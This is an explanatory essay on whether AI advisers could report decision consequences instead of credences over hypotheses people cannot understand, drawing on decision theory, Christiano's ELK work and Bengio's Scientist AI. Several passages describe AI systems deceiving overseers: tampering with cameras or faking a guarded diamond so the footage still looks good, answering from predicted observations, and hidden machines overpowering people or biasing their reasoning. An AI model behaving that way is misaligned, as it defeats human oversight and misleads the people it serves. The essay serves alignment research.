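# Reporting Decision-Relevant Consequences Instead of Credences over Hypotheses People Cannot Understand

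## The problem and the proposal

An AI system that gives advice under uncertainty has to convey that uncertainty, usually by giving a probability for each hypothesis it is considering. This works badly if the hypotheses involve concepts that no person has. Consequence reporting is a proposal for that case. The system leaves its hypotheses unstated and reports what its uncertainty means for the decision at hand, in terms its users already understand. The idea draws on decision theory (the study of rational choice) and on AI safety research about translating between an AI's picture of the world and a human one.

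A credence is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is worth $50 on average. The value of information is how much learning a fact before choosing would raise the expected utility of the choice. A weather forecast has such value for a farmer who would delay the harvest if it predicted rain, but none for a farmer who will harvest regardless. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about seven times in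 ten. Coarse-graining means grouping distinct states into one category and ignoring their differences, as when a school marks both a child with measles and a child at the beach "absent."

### Two models of the world

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the translation problem with two world models. The human model contains a set S of possible courses of events, a probability distribution P over them (cars are probably on the road, fish are probably in the ocean), and a rule O that gives what people would observe in each case. The AI's model has the same form, with its own set S′, probabilities P′ and rule O′. Both models cover the same observations, such as video footage, but they differ in how they represent the world that produces them. For example, people may think in terms of rigid objects that they can count in a bag, while the AI tracks small parts that drift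 from one whole to another.

Each member of S′ is a fine-grained state, a full description of how things are in the AI's own model. To answer a question in ordinary language, the AI needs a translation map, c: S′ → S, which maps each fine-grained state to a state in the human model. The AI works out how likely each fine-grained state is given the observations, uses c to convert these probabilities into probabilities over states in the human model, and bases its answer on those.

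The map loses information. In Christiano's example, an AI models bacteria and a human does not. The translation drops every fact about which bacteria live where, and the effects of the bacteria look like noise in the human's model, where Alice is "sick" and sicknesses behave unpredictably.

The map may also be hard to learn, and an easier substitute is for the AI to predict what people will observe and then give whatever answer they would infer from it. This matches the map's answers as long as the observations are sound. But if someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room, the substitute yields "cat" where the proper map yields "hacked camera." Christiano worried that training might produce the substitute, because it needs only the two world models and no separate map between them. The same worry applies to consequence reports, since they are also in human terms. An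 AI could forecast that people will see good results instead of forecasting whether the results will be good.

The two models also make precise the idea of a hypothesis that people cannot understand. A hypothesis H corresponds to the set of fine-grained states in which it is true. If c sends one state inside that set and one state outside it to the same human state, no description in human terms separates H from its negation in every case. H is then an illegible hypothesis, meaning one that the AI uses but its users lack the concepts to state. For example, if people's only concepts are "sick" and "healthy", their model does not distinguish a contaminated well from a clean one when nobody drinks from it.

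*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, argues that whether an advanced AI would have many such hypotheses depends on the kind of concept involved. The essay considers a drift toward alien concepts unlikely for everyday objects, such as trees, food and people, because there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. It considers the drift very likely for theoretical concepts, because people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. This argument is based on the history of human science, not on findings about AI systems. If it is right, it favors consequence reporting, because much of what people care about in a decision falls under everyday concepts even when the causes do not.

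### What "70% for H" leaves the listener with

During a dry summer, people are falling sick in a hypothetical town that has never heard of germs. The town's adviser understands bacteria and has a credence of 0.7 in H, the hypothesis that a particular bacterium is in the town's well. The townspeople have no words for H, so the adviser tells them "70% for H."

The townspeople can do little with this credence. One standard way to give a credence practical meaning is through betting. On the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with a credence of 0.7 in a claim can accept paying up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. But the townspeople cannot tell whether such a ticket has won. They also cannot revise the number, because they do not know whether a new case of sickness counts for or against H. Revising it would mean ruling out the possibilities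 that conflict with the new evidence and rescaling the rest. They cannot check the adviser's calibration either, since they cannot tell whether hypotheses like H are true. Above all, the number does not help them decide whether to close the well.

Labeling the hypothesis "number 17" would help the town slightly, because people could then track its probability. But to act on that probability, they would need to know what each option leads to if number 17 is true and if it is false. An adviser that can tell them all of this can also average the outcomes of each option, weighted by probability, and the townspeople would then no longer need the label.

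### Three kinds of consequence report

The proposal is to report the result of that averaging and leave out the hypothesis. Christiano tentatively endorsed the idea behind it, that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. A consequence report takes one of three forms, and the adviser in the dry town can give an example of each. Suppose that leaving the well open will kill 50 people by autumn if the bacterium is present and nobody if it is absent. Closing the well will kill 10 people either way, because the only other water is a day's walk away.

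A report of expected outcomes would read, "If the well stays open, expect 35 deaths by autumn; if you close it, expect 10." The 35 comes from 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0, so it still depends on the credence of 0.7, even though the report no longer mentions the bacterium.

A report on the value of information would be "Giving the calves well water for three days before you decide would save three lives on average." Assume that the trial shows for certain whether the bacterium is there and that the delay causes no harm. The town would then close the well if the bacterium is there (10 deaths) and leave it open if not (none), for an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 deaths. Without the trial, the best choice is to close the well, with 10 expected deaths.

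The adviser could make a checkable prediction by saying, "There is a 70% chance that at least a dozen more people who drink from the well will fall sick by Sunday, whatever you decide." This assumes that the cases will appear if and only if the bacterium is present. The adviser is again reporting the 0.7, but now as the probability of an event the townspeople can count. One such prediction proves little, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either result, but a long run of them would let the town judge the adviser's calibration. A consequence report may therefore contain many probabilities, but it omits the hypotheses that gave rise to them.

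A recommendation, such as "Close the well," differs from all of this because it names only the option to take. It would be the same whether the expected deaths were 35 with the well open and 10 with it closed, or 11 and 10, and a town with strong reasons to keep its well open would want to know which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory needs a function that assigns utilities to consequences and a function that assigns probabilities. A recommendation depends on both, so a townsman who dislikes the advice cannot tell whether he and the adviser disagree about the facts or about what matters. If he is told the expected deaths, he can at least add what the adviser left out, such as the harvest that will fail without the well.

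### The rival approach: put the hypotheses into words

Another approach is to build an AI whose hypotheses are in human language from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI," which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories, and another estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over them. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the system. In a sample from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

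*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal version. Its Predictor estimates the probability of a statement, given a context and the training data. Some statements concern latent variables, which are causes or facts that the data do not show directly. The training data separate verified facts from records that somebody made a claim. Whenever a record shows that an author wrote X, the Predictor must treat "X is true" as one possible latent cause of the record and assign it a probability. A user can then ask how likely X is to be true, as well as what people say about it.

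Such a system outputs the credences that a consequence report leaves out. These credences are useful to the extent that people understand the statements they apply to, and the system's designers have reasons to expect that people will. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that training would favor compact theories that allow prediction with little computation, and that in human science such theories tend to be short causal mechanisms in mathematics or plain language. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, add that the system would have to make predictions through a causal model whose variables get their meaning from the reuse of words across many contexts.

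The weak point is that a short theory can still be unintelligible to its users. The basic equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page, but would have meant nothing to a reader in the year 500. The formal version also allows theories written in computer code of any length, though it favors shorter ones, so users may be unable to understand a hypothesis that is properly stated in the system's language. As a last resort, when nothing more compact will do, the 2025 proposal even allows a "theory" that consists of the parameters of a specialized machine-learning predictor. These are the cases in which someone would want a consequence report.

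Bengio is open about the gap. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift away from their wording, and suggested tests to catch it. (ELK, for "eliciting latent knowledge," is the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes when that differs from what people would say.) In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he allowed that the network could hold other beliefs that are not in natural language. Bengio and colleagues make the same concession in the formal paper. How much would stay unsaid is anyone's guess for now, because the system was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

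The two approaches partly overlap, because Scientist AI includes a guardrail based on consequences. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compares that with the risk of staying silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. LawZero gives the example of a recipe for a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that the recipe works at 55%, but the user never sees that number, because the system also estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can estimate the "information gain" from an experiment. This is close to the value of information, but it measures only how much uncertainty an experiment removes. An experiment can remove a great deal of uncertainty without changing what anyone should do.

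Scientist AI needs human concepts for the hypotheses, and a consequence report needs them for the options and outcomes. In the dry town, the options were to close the well or leave it open. Nobody listed boiling the water, because people who have never heard of germs have no reason to propose it, and an adviser that only scores the town's list would never suggest it. The outcome category was deaths by autumn, which leaves out anyone who recovers and carries the infection to the next village. Both gaps exist because the people who chose the options and the outcome category did not have the hypothesis that the report was meant to spare them from having to understand.

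Decision theorists study a version of this problem without AI. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a person's limited picture of the world, or "small world" in the statistician Leonard Savage's term, is adequate for assessing a given decision. The town's two options and its death count make up a very small world, and the adviser knows a larger one. Does a consequence report avoid the need to represent the adviser's hypotheses in human terms, or does that need remain, hidden in the choice of options and outcomes?

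## Calculating expected outcomes when the hypotheses stay unnamed

The adviser in the dry town reached its forecast of 35 deaths by averaging over two hypotheses. The same calculation works for any number of hypotheses, even if nobody can say what they are. But it needs a value for every outcome category, and people can only supply values for the categories they have.

### Averaging over the hypotheses

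Write h for a hypothesis, a for an option and o for an outcome category. The adviser starts with a credence P(h) in each hypothesis. It also has a forecast P(o | a, h), the probability of outcome o if people choose option a and hypothesis h is true. The probability it reports is

P(o | a) = Σₕ P(h) × P(o | a, h)

where Σₕ means "add up over all the hypotheses." The result is the probability of an outcome given an option, and h no longer appears in it. The formula assumes that the choice has no effect on which hypothesis is true, as with a bacterium that is either in the well or not, whatever the town decides.

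To get from outcomes to expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome, U(o), by its probability and add up again:

EU(a) = Σₒ U(o) × P(o | a)

Suppose an AI is advising a farming district on whether to deploy a microbe that may help its crop. The AI is considering three hypotheses about how the microbe works. People cannot understand these hypotheses, so the AI can only identify them by number.

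| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's credence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the crop thrives if the farmers deploy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it thrives if they hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the microbe, the chance of a thriving crop is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.78. Without it, the chance is 0.6. The farmers value a thriving crop at 100 and a failed one at 0, so deploying scores 78 and holding back scores 60. The AI can report, "The crop has a 78% chance of thriving with the microbe and a 60% chance without it," and the farmers can calculate the scores and choose for themselves.

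For someone who wants to maximize expected utility, this report is as useful as the full list of hypotheses. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) derives the general result that averaging the forecasts and then choosing gives the same option as calculating the utilities under each hypothesis and averaging those. Picking the most likely hypothesis and acting as if it were certain loses information. An AI that did so here would tell the farmers they had a 90% chance of success, and they would fail more often than they expected.

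The result also depends on the farmers' attitude to risk. Simeone shows that a cautious agent who wants to know what it can count on with, say, 95% probability has to look at the bad end of the range as well as the average. A district that could not survive a failed crop would therefore need to know the 22% chance of failure, not just the score of 78. Either way, the hypotheses can stay unnamed as long as the report gives the probabilities of the outcomes.

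### De Finetti's case for leaving hypotheses out

Some statisticians would say that the farmers have lost nothing. Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities belong to observable events. Statistical models also contain parameters, the numbers that distinguish one hypothesis from another, such as the share of white balls in an urn. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that, on his view, a parameter has no probability in its own right and is only a tool for predicting future observations from past ones. If so, the only purpose of hypotheses is to be used in the averaging formula, and a consequence report gives the only meaningful probabilities.

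De Finetti's reason had to do with betting. A bet needs an outcome that both sides can see, as *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) points out, so a probability that nobody could ever bet on has no content for him. The dry town had this difficulty with "70% for H." The statistician Dennis Lindley expressed the same attitude through notation, in which Greek letters stand for parameters and Roman letters for observations. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) quotes him under the heading of "predictivism": "We should be concentrating not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters."

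De Finetti also proved a theorem about endless series of observations whose order carries no information, such as draws from an urn when each ball is put back after the draw. Anyone with consistent probabilities for such a series predicts as if some hidden long-run frequency governed it and they had a definite credence in each possible frequency. The predictions fix those credences uniquely, so someone who had all of the forecaster's predictions could work backward to its hypotheses, or at least to the part of them that affects what people observe.

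Suppose the AI predicted the results of an endless series of plots treated with the microbe. We could infer from its predictions that it has a credence of 0.7 that 90% of the plots thrive and a credence of 0.3 that 50% do, but not that the 0.7 combines 0.6 for hypothesis 1 and 0.1 for hypothesis 3, because those two hypotheses make the same predictions about crops. If crops were all that anyone cared about, this distinction would not matter and de Finetti would be right to ignore it.

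His rule also leaves open what counts as observable, and Fortini and Petrone set that question aside. A change in the soil that any chemist could measure is observable in one sense, but farmers who have no concept of it could not settle a bet on it.

### Working out which uncertainties matter

The value of information comes from the same ingredients. For each hypothesis, take the option that would be best if people knew the hypothesis to be true. Average the expected utilities of those best options, and subtract what the best option scores today:

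VOI = Σₕ P(h) × maxₐ EU(a | h) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here "maxₐ" means the score of the best option, and EU(a | h) is the expected utility of option a if h is true. If the farmers knew which hypothesis was true, they would deploy under hypotheses 1 and 3 and score 90, and hold back under hypothesis 2 and score 60. Their average score would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 81. They can get 78 now, so learning the true hypothesis is worth 3 points.

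The farmers cannot learn that hypothesis 2 is true, because they cannot understand it. They can still run a test, and the AI can tell them what the test is worth. Health economists calculate this kind of value to decide which medical research to pay for. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) distinguish three quantities in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning everything in the model, as in the figure of 3 above. The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, exactly. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study of a particular size, which usually leaves some doubt.

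Their worked example is a policy that would halve air pollution from traffic. The model estimates how many strokes the policy would prevent each year, and the authority will adopt it if the expected number is above 500, a threshold representing the policy's costs. The estimate is 375, with a 95% range of about 120 to 800, so the authority does nothing for now. If the true number is 300, doing nothing is right and better knowledge would gain nothing. If it is 650, better knowledge would lead the authority to adopt the policy, for a gain of 150 prevented strokes after accounting for the policy's costs. The computer finds the value of perfect information by drawing thousands of possible sets of parameters at random, calculating the gain for each, and averaging the results.

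Finding the value of a single parameter takes more work, because the others stay uncertain. Jackson and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Draw many random sets of parameters and calculate how well each option does with each set.
2. For each option, fit a smooth curve that predicts its result from the one parameter of interest. The curve averages over everything else.
3. For each draw, pick the option whose curve is higher, as someone who knew only that parameter would.
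4. Average the results of those choices and subtract the result of the best option today.

The method never uses the meaning of the parameter. In the pollution model, four numbers define the curve that links exposure to stroke risk, and Jackson and colleagues treat them as a single item because any study of exposure and risk would inform all four. An official can decide whether to pay for such a study without knowing what any of the numbers stands for. An AI that reports consequences could value a study in the same way, even if nobody understands its parameters.

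The farmers can get this kind of detail too. If they learned only whether hypothesis 2 is true, they would deploy when it is false (90 points, with probability 0.7) and hold back when it is true (60 points, with probability 0.3). The average is 81 points, so answering this one question is worth the full 3 points. Learning only whether hypothesis 3 is true would be worth nothing, because they would deploy either way.

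A real test may be worth less than knowing the answer to the question it addresses. Suppose that the farmers first try the microbe on one plot, and that plots succeed or fail independently given the hypothesis. If the plot fails, the AI's forecast for the treated crop drops from 78% to about 63%. This is still better than 60%, so the farmers would use the microbe whether or not the plot failed, and the trial is worth nothing. With two plots, there is an 8% chance that both fail. The forecast would then drop to about 53% and the farmers would not use the microbe, which makes the two-plot trial worth about half a percentage point.

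Resolving a large uncertainty can be worthless for the same reason. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (Heaps and Gavan, 2026) reviewed three analyses of expensive cancer treatments. One of them, by Carey and colleagues (2023), studied tisagenlecleucel, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, for about 36 lymphoma patients a year in Ireland. At the list price of €301,762, the treatment had no chance of meeting the Irish standard of €45,000 per year of healthy life gained, so perfect information was worth €0. When Carey and colleagues lowered the price until the treatment just met the standard, perfect information was worth €3,989,438 over ten years, and learning the survival parameters alone was worth €1,128,053. The uncertainty about survival was the same at both prices, but resolving it could change the decision only at the lower one.

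So the value of information depends as much on what people stand to gain or lose as on what they don't know. Warnings about value-of-information estimates usually concern missing uncertainty. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* notes that the value of perfect information is an upper limit only for the uncertainty the modelers have described, and that they may have left some out. The estimates can be wrong just as easily when modelers describe all the uncertainty but omit some of what people stand to gain or lose.

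### One category, two values

Now suppose hypothesis 3 also implies that the microbe makes a crop thrive by changing the soil in a way that people have no word for. If they understood the change, they would hate it, and they would value a thriving crop that came with it at −200 in total instead of 100. The AI's credences and forecasts stay the same, and the farmers' categories are still "thrives" and "fails."

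In the calculation for deploying, hypothesis 3's contribution falls from 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 points to 0.1 × 0.9 × (−200) = −18, which lowers the total from 78 to 51. Holding back still scores 60, so it is now the better choice. If the farmers knew the true hypothesis, they would deploy under hypothesis 1 and hold back under the other two, for an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, which is 18 more than they can get without knowing.

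| | Using the farmers' categories | Counting the soil change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crop thrives if they deploy | 78% | 78% |
| Score for deploying | 78 | 51 |
| Score for holding back | 60 | 60 |
| Value of learning the true hypothesis | 3 | 18 |
| Value of learning only whether hypothesis 2 is true | 3 | 0 |
| Value of learning only whether hypothesis 3 is true | 0 | 15 |

The last two rows are perhaps the most worrying. The report in the farmers' categories leads them to make the wrong choice and also to spend their research money on the wrong question. They would pay to find out whether hypothesis 2 is true, but the answer is now worth nothing, because they should hold back either way. Finding out about hypothesis 3 is worth 15 points, yet they would pay nothing for it. Planting more trial plots would not help them, because a trial that records only whether crops thrive can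 separate hypothesis 2 from the others but cannot tell hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 3.

A farmer couldn't detect the problem by checking the forecasting record either. The 78% was calibrated throughout, so the AI would appear reliable. Calibration is a weak standard anyway, since, as Simeone points out, a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always quotes the long-run average is also calibrated. He also gives a proof that acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy, on average, for anyone who has only the forecast to go on. But the proof assumes that utility depends only on the action and the state being forecast. In the crop case utility also depends on the soil, so the proof doesn't apply.

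The example does not rely on an extreme credence. If hypotheses 1 and 2 keep their two-to-one ratio, holding back is the better choice once the credence in hypothesis 3 passes about 6.5%. The size of the harm matters more. At the current credences, deploying is the better choice as long as the farmers would value a thriving crop with the soil change above −100.

### Jeffrey's averaging

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, published in 1965, shows what went wrong. Jeffrey gave a value to propositions of every kind, whether they describe actions, outcomes or the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states his rule as

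Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here Des(p) is the desirability of a proposition p, and the pᵢ are the different ways p can be true. So the value of a category is the average value of the fine-grained states inside it, weighted by each state's probability given that the category occurs.

With the microbe, the crop has a 0.78 probability of thriving, and 0.09 of this comes from hypothesis 3, so about 11.5% of thriving crops would come with the soil change. The value of "the crop thrives" under deployment is therefore 0.885 × 100 + 0.115 × (−200), or about 65.4. Multiplying that by 0.78 gives 51, the right answer. The farmers got 78 because they used 100, the value of the kind of thriving crop they had in mind.

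Jeffrey's rule works at any level of detail. The ways in which a proposition can be true may themselves be uncertain prospects, and nobody has to break them down into final, fully described results. The rule therefore allows everyday categories, provided that somebody assigns the right average to each one. The farmers cannot do this, because the average depends on states that they cannot describe.

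A consequence report is therefore safe if people would value every state within a category equally, so that there is nothing to average, or if the AI does the averaging with its own idea of what people value and reports that the thriving crop is worth 65.4 or that deploying scores 51. But having the AI do the averaging gives up much of what made the proposal attractive. The farmers would be relying on the AI's estimate of how they would feel about something they have never thought of, and the report, like a bare recommendation, would mix the AI's view of the facts with its view of what matters.

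The farmers could sometimes use a wrong value and still choose correctly. If "thrives" covered the same mixture of outcomes whether or not they used the microbe, its value would be 65.4 under both options. Deploying would then score 51 and holding back about 39. Farmers who used 100 instead would overstate the stakes but still choose to deploy. The problem in the example arises because the soil change comes with only one of the options. That is likely to be common, since a new technology tends to have side effects that would not occur without it.

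Decision theorists have long known that the description of an outcome must include everything that matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" has to include the weather. It may also have to include whether a friend who loves lemonade is visiting. The shopper can add these details whenever she thinks of them, but the farmers have no means of thinking of the category "thrives with the soil change," and no guarantee that the categories they do have capture every difference they would care about.

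### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972; first edition 1954) met the same difficulty when he tried to say when a small world, or simplified picture of a decision, is good enough. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. On the simplest analysis, Jones is comparing three sure enjoyments, but each is a gamble that has not been settled yet. The convertible may be worth having only if he gets the long, warm-weather vacation he hopes for. He would regret buying either car if an illness in the family were about to use up his savings, and he would regret keeping the cash if prices were about to soar.

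Savage called the complete picture the "grand world." He wrote that a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, meaning that its result is still uncertain. For example, the farmers treat "the crop thrives" as a final outcome, but in the AI's model it could still turn out to be either a good harvest or a bad bargain.

He then looked for the condition under which a small world gives the right answers. Roughly, the average difference in value between any two consequences has to be the same whichever small-world event occurs. A lottery with a car as its prize meets this condition, because the winning ticket's number doesn't affect how useful a car is. The crop case does not. Averaged over the three hypotheses, a thriving crop under deployment is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70 points more than a failed one. If the crop thrives, the average difference is 65.4, because a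 thriving crop is evidence against hypothesis 2 and so makes hypothesis 3 a little more likely.

Because of this gap, multiplying an accurate forecast by a correct average value can give the wrong score. If farmers somehow learned that a thriving crop is worth 70 on average and multiplied that by the calibrated forecast of 78%, they would score deployment at 54.6 instead of the correct 51. To get 51, they would have to use a probability of about 73%, which is wrong as a forecast. Savage showed that, in general, a person's choices in a small world can obey all of Savage's rules of rational choice and still fit probabilities that differ from the true ones. He called such a world a "pseudo-microcosm."

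According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage said that applying his theory outside small worlds would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous." Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, rejects the inference that expected utility is therefore the wrong tool for advice about large and poorly understood decisions. He was replying to supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, which holds that people handle deep uncertainty by means of stories. They faulted probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems while praising their own theory for its treatment of small-world ones, which Greco calls a double standard. Giving advice as a story does not avoid the problem either. If the AI had told the farmers a story about the microbe instead of giving them numbers, it would still have needed a word for what happens to the soil.

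### Flagging a category that hides a difference

The AI can partly remedy this by warning people when a category hides a difference they would probably care about. It might tell the farmers, "With the microbe, the crop has a 78% chance of thriving. If it thrives, there is about a one in nine chance that the soil will also change in a way that you have no word for and would probably dislike."

From the warning, the farmers learn that 100 is the wrong value for a thriving crop. The warning can also include how far off that value must be to change the decision. Deploying stops being the better choice when a thriving crop with the soil change is worth less than −100, meaning that avoiding the change is worth more than two good harvests. The AI can calculate this threshold without knowing exactly how much people would mind the change. It needs only a rough idea of whether their objection would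 exceed the threshold, which takes less knowledge than the full averaging does.

The farmers still cannot easily say whether they would give up two harvests to avoid something they cannot picture, but they now have a reason to investigate it. A soil test that settled whether hypothesis 3 is true would be worth 15 points, and the AI could describe the test by telling the farmers what to do and what color the sample might turn. In time they might understand the change and add it to their own categories.

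*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) defends this approach. Savage assumed that an ideal reasoner already takes every consideration into account implicitly, so spelling one out could never change the choice. The paper treats such changes as normal and proposes that people start with a small world and enlarge it as they go.

Deciding when the AI should raise a flag is harder. Every category hides differences, as the lemonade example shows, and people would soon stop listening to an adviser that flagged them all. The health economists' principle suggests flagging a difference only if knowing more about it could change the choice. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that the farmers would not mind the soil change and would value the crop at 100, or that they would hate it and value the crop at −200. The average is −50, so deploying scores 69 + 0.09 × (−50) = 64.5, which still beats holding back.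 But if the farmers could tell the AI which it is, they would deploy in the first case and score 78, and hold back in the second and score 60. The average would then be 69, so asking them raises the expected score by 4.5 points. The AI should therefore raise the flag, even though it currently expects deploying the microbe to score higher than holding back.

The filter only works if the AI has roughly the right idea of what people might care about. An AI that was sure the farmers cared only about crops would find no difference worth flagging, and the farmers could not tell its report from one about a microbe with no hidden effects.

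Savage thought the risk of being misled by a bad small world was remote, but he admitted that he could not find a usable way to check for one, and called this "ground for caution." The check requires knowledge of the grand world. An AI with a detailed model is better placed to make it, since it can tell that thriving crops fall into two kinds and how common each kind is, but it still has to guess what people would think of them. That guess is most reliable when the hidden difference resembles something people have already judged, such as a poisoned stream. Illegible hypotheses are most likely to produce differences that resemble nothing people know, where the guess is least reliable.

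## Whether everything that matters shows up in consequences people understand

The report misled the farmers because "the crop thrives" left out a change in the soil that they would have hated if they had understood it. Christiano's argument for reporting consequences implies that a harm like this cannot stay hidden forever, because events people cannot understand harm them only through effects they can understand, such as the loss of health, freedom or the ability to think clearly. If he is right, an AI that forecasts those effects accurately and far enough ahead leaves out nothing that matters.

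### The tiny machines

Christiano tested the idea in 2021 on a case he called simple but unrealistic. An AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. When the AI translates the plan's early results into human terms, it leaves out the machines, and people appear to be in charge. But the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are steering the future. People who ask "Are we in control?" get the wrong answer. They may also get the wrong answer to "Are we safe, and free to think things through in the way we want?", because the machines could be influencing their thinking.

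He had expected this to be a severe problem. After more thought he decided it was probably manageable, though he found the question complicated and was not confident of his answer. His main reason is that people can judge the machines later. For now they need to stay safe and keep reasoning well, while the AI keeps their options open. If that works, they will eventually learn about the machines, along with everything else in the AI's model, and can then decide whether they were really in control.

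This plan fails if the machines corrupt people's reasoning in the meantime. Christiano answers that people already have preferences, in human terms, about how they reason, so anything that spoils their reasoning must have an effect that human terms can describe. Suppose the machines bias events in people's brains that look random, so that people end up choosing to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI that understands the bias could point out that these events, taken together, favor paperclips. People trusted their brains partly because they assumed that the noise in them favored nothing in particular, and they don't need to know how the machines work to see that this assumption was false.

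An AI might miss the bias if it looks only a few weeks ahead and people would need decades to discover that they were unhappy with the result. Christiano replies that an AI able to cause or prevent such trouble must already be reasoning in some general way about the long run. People need honest access to that reasoning, which they can have without a word for the machines. He replies similarly to the worry that the planning might happen inside the computers made of tiny machines. He argues that the AI then either understands in general terms why those computers favor certain results or simulates them step by step, and either way it has knowledge it could translate.

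These replies are most convincing for harm that somebody plans, because a planner has to know roughly what a plan will achieve, and an equally capable AI can forecast the same thing. They are less convincing for accidents. Nobody chose the microbe for its effect on the soil, so nobody may have worked out how people will feel about that effect in thirty years. Christiano also attached the condition that people can otherwise compete with their AI, which might not hold if the AI is far ahead of its users.

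Letting people judge a choice later is also less reassuring when the choice is hard to reverse. Farmers who come to understand what the microbe did cannot take it out of the soil. To protect them, the AI would have to forecast their judgment before they use it: "There is a 9% chance that you will one day understand what this did to your soil and wish you had not used it." This forecast is in human terms, so it is compatible with Christiano's argument. But like the warning about the soil, it depends on the AI's guess about what people would value.

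### Questions people can already ask

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this line of thought into a standard for what an AI should have to answer. Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers long sequences of actions that nobody can follow, and people judge each sequence by a predicted video of the result. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. People may not know how the tampering works, but they understand the question "Is the diamond still there?"

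"Narrow elicitation" means getting good answers to questions that already mean something to people, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. The AI does not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases, and it may leave out important events that people have no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety, because in a future that is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy.

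The questions are meant to establish why things look the way they do. Suppose a video shows people living normal lives. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and a working camera filmed them. But the camera could be filming a moving picture, automata built to look human, or actors who have learned to look happy. Tiny computers could also be controlling some of the people's neurons. In each of these alternatives, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. Narrow elicitation has to determine whether the ordinary explanation is true, but if it is false, narrow elicitation does not have to describe what happened instead.

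For this reason "something beyond your ken happened" can be an adequate answer. Suppose people ask an AI for a strawberry on a plate, and it assembles one from scratch by methods they cannot understand. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to answer truthfully about where the object came from, but not to settle the debatable question of whether it counts as a strawberry. The AI could not truthfully say that somebody picked it from a plant. It could truthfully say "something beyond your ken happened", and anyone who wanted a picked strawberry would then know that they had not got one.

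Christiano and colleagues would also accept an AI that called such events "chance", as long as it used the word only for whatever people treat as noise. They regard the difference between "chance" and "beyond your ken" as minor, but it could matter considerably to someone making a decision, because "beyond your ken" gives them a reason to investigate before going ahead that "chance" does not.

In the miasma example, people have a mistaken concept rather than a missing one. An AI knows that viruses cause the flu, but the people it advises blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall sick after a party, and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters, the AI should tell them that miasma was present, because something real causes the clusters they attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should tell them that miasma was not the cause, even though the cluster looks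 the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a serious failure, because the concept is too poor to support clear-cut statements.

Consequence reports have an advantage in this case. A town given the answer "miasma" during a cholera outbreak might air out its houses and keep drinking the water, even though that answer was correct by the standard above. A forecast of how many people would fall sick if they aired out their houses, and how many if they stopped using the well, would lead them to the right remedy without mentioning miasma.

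### Plans that look like noise

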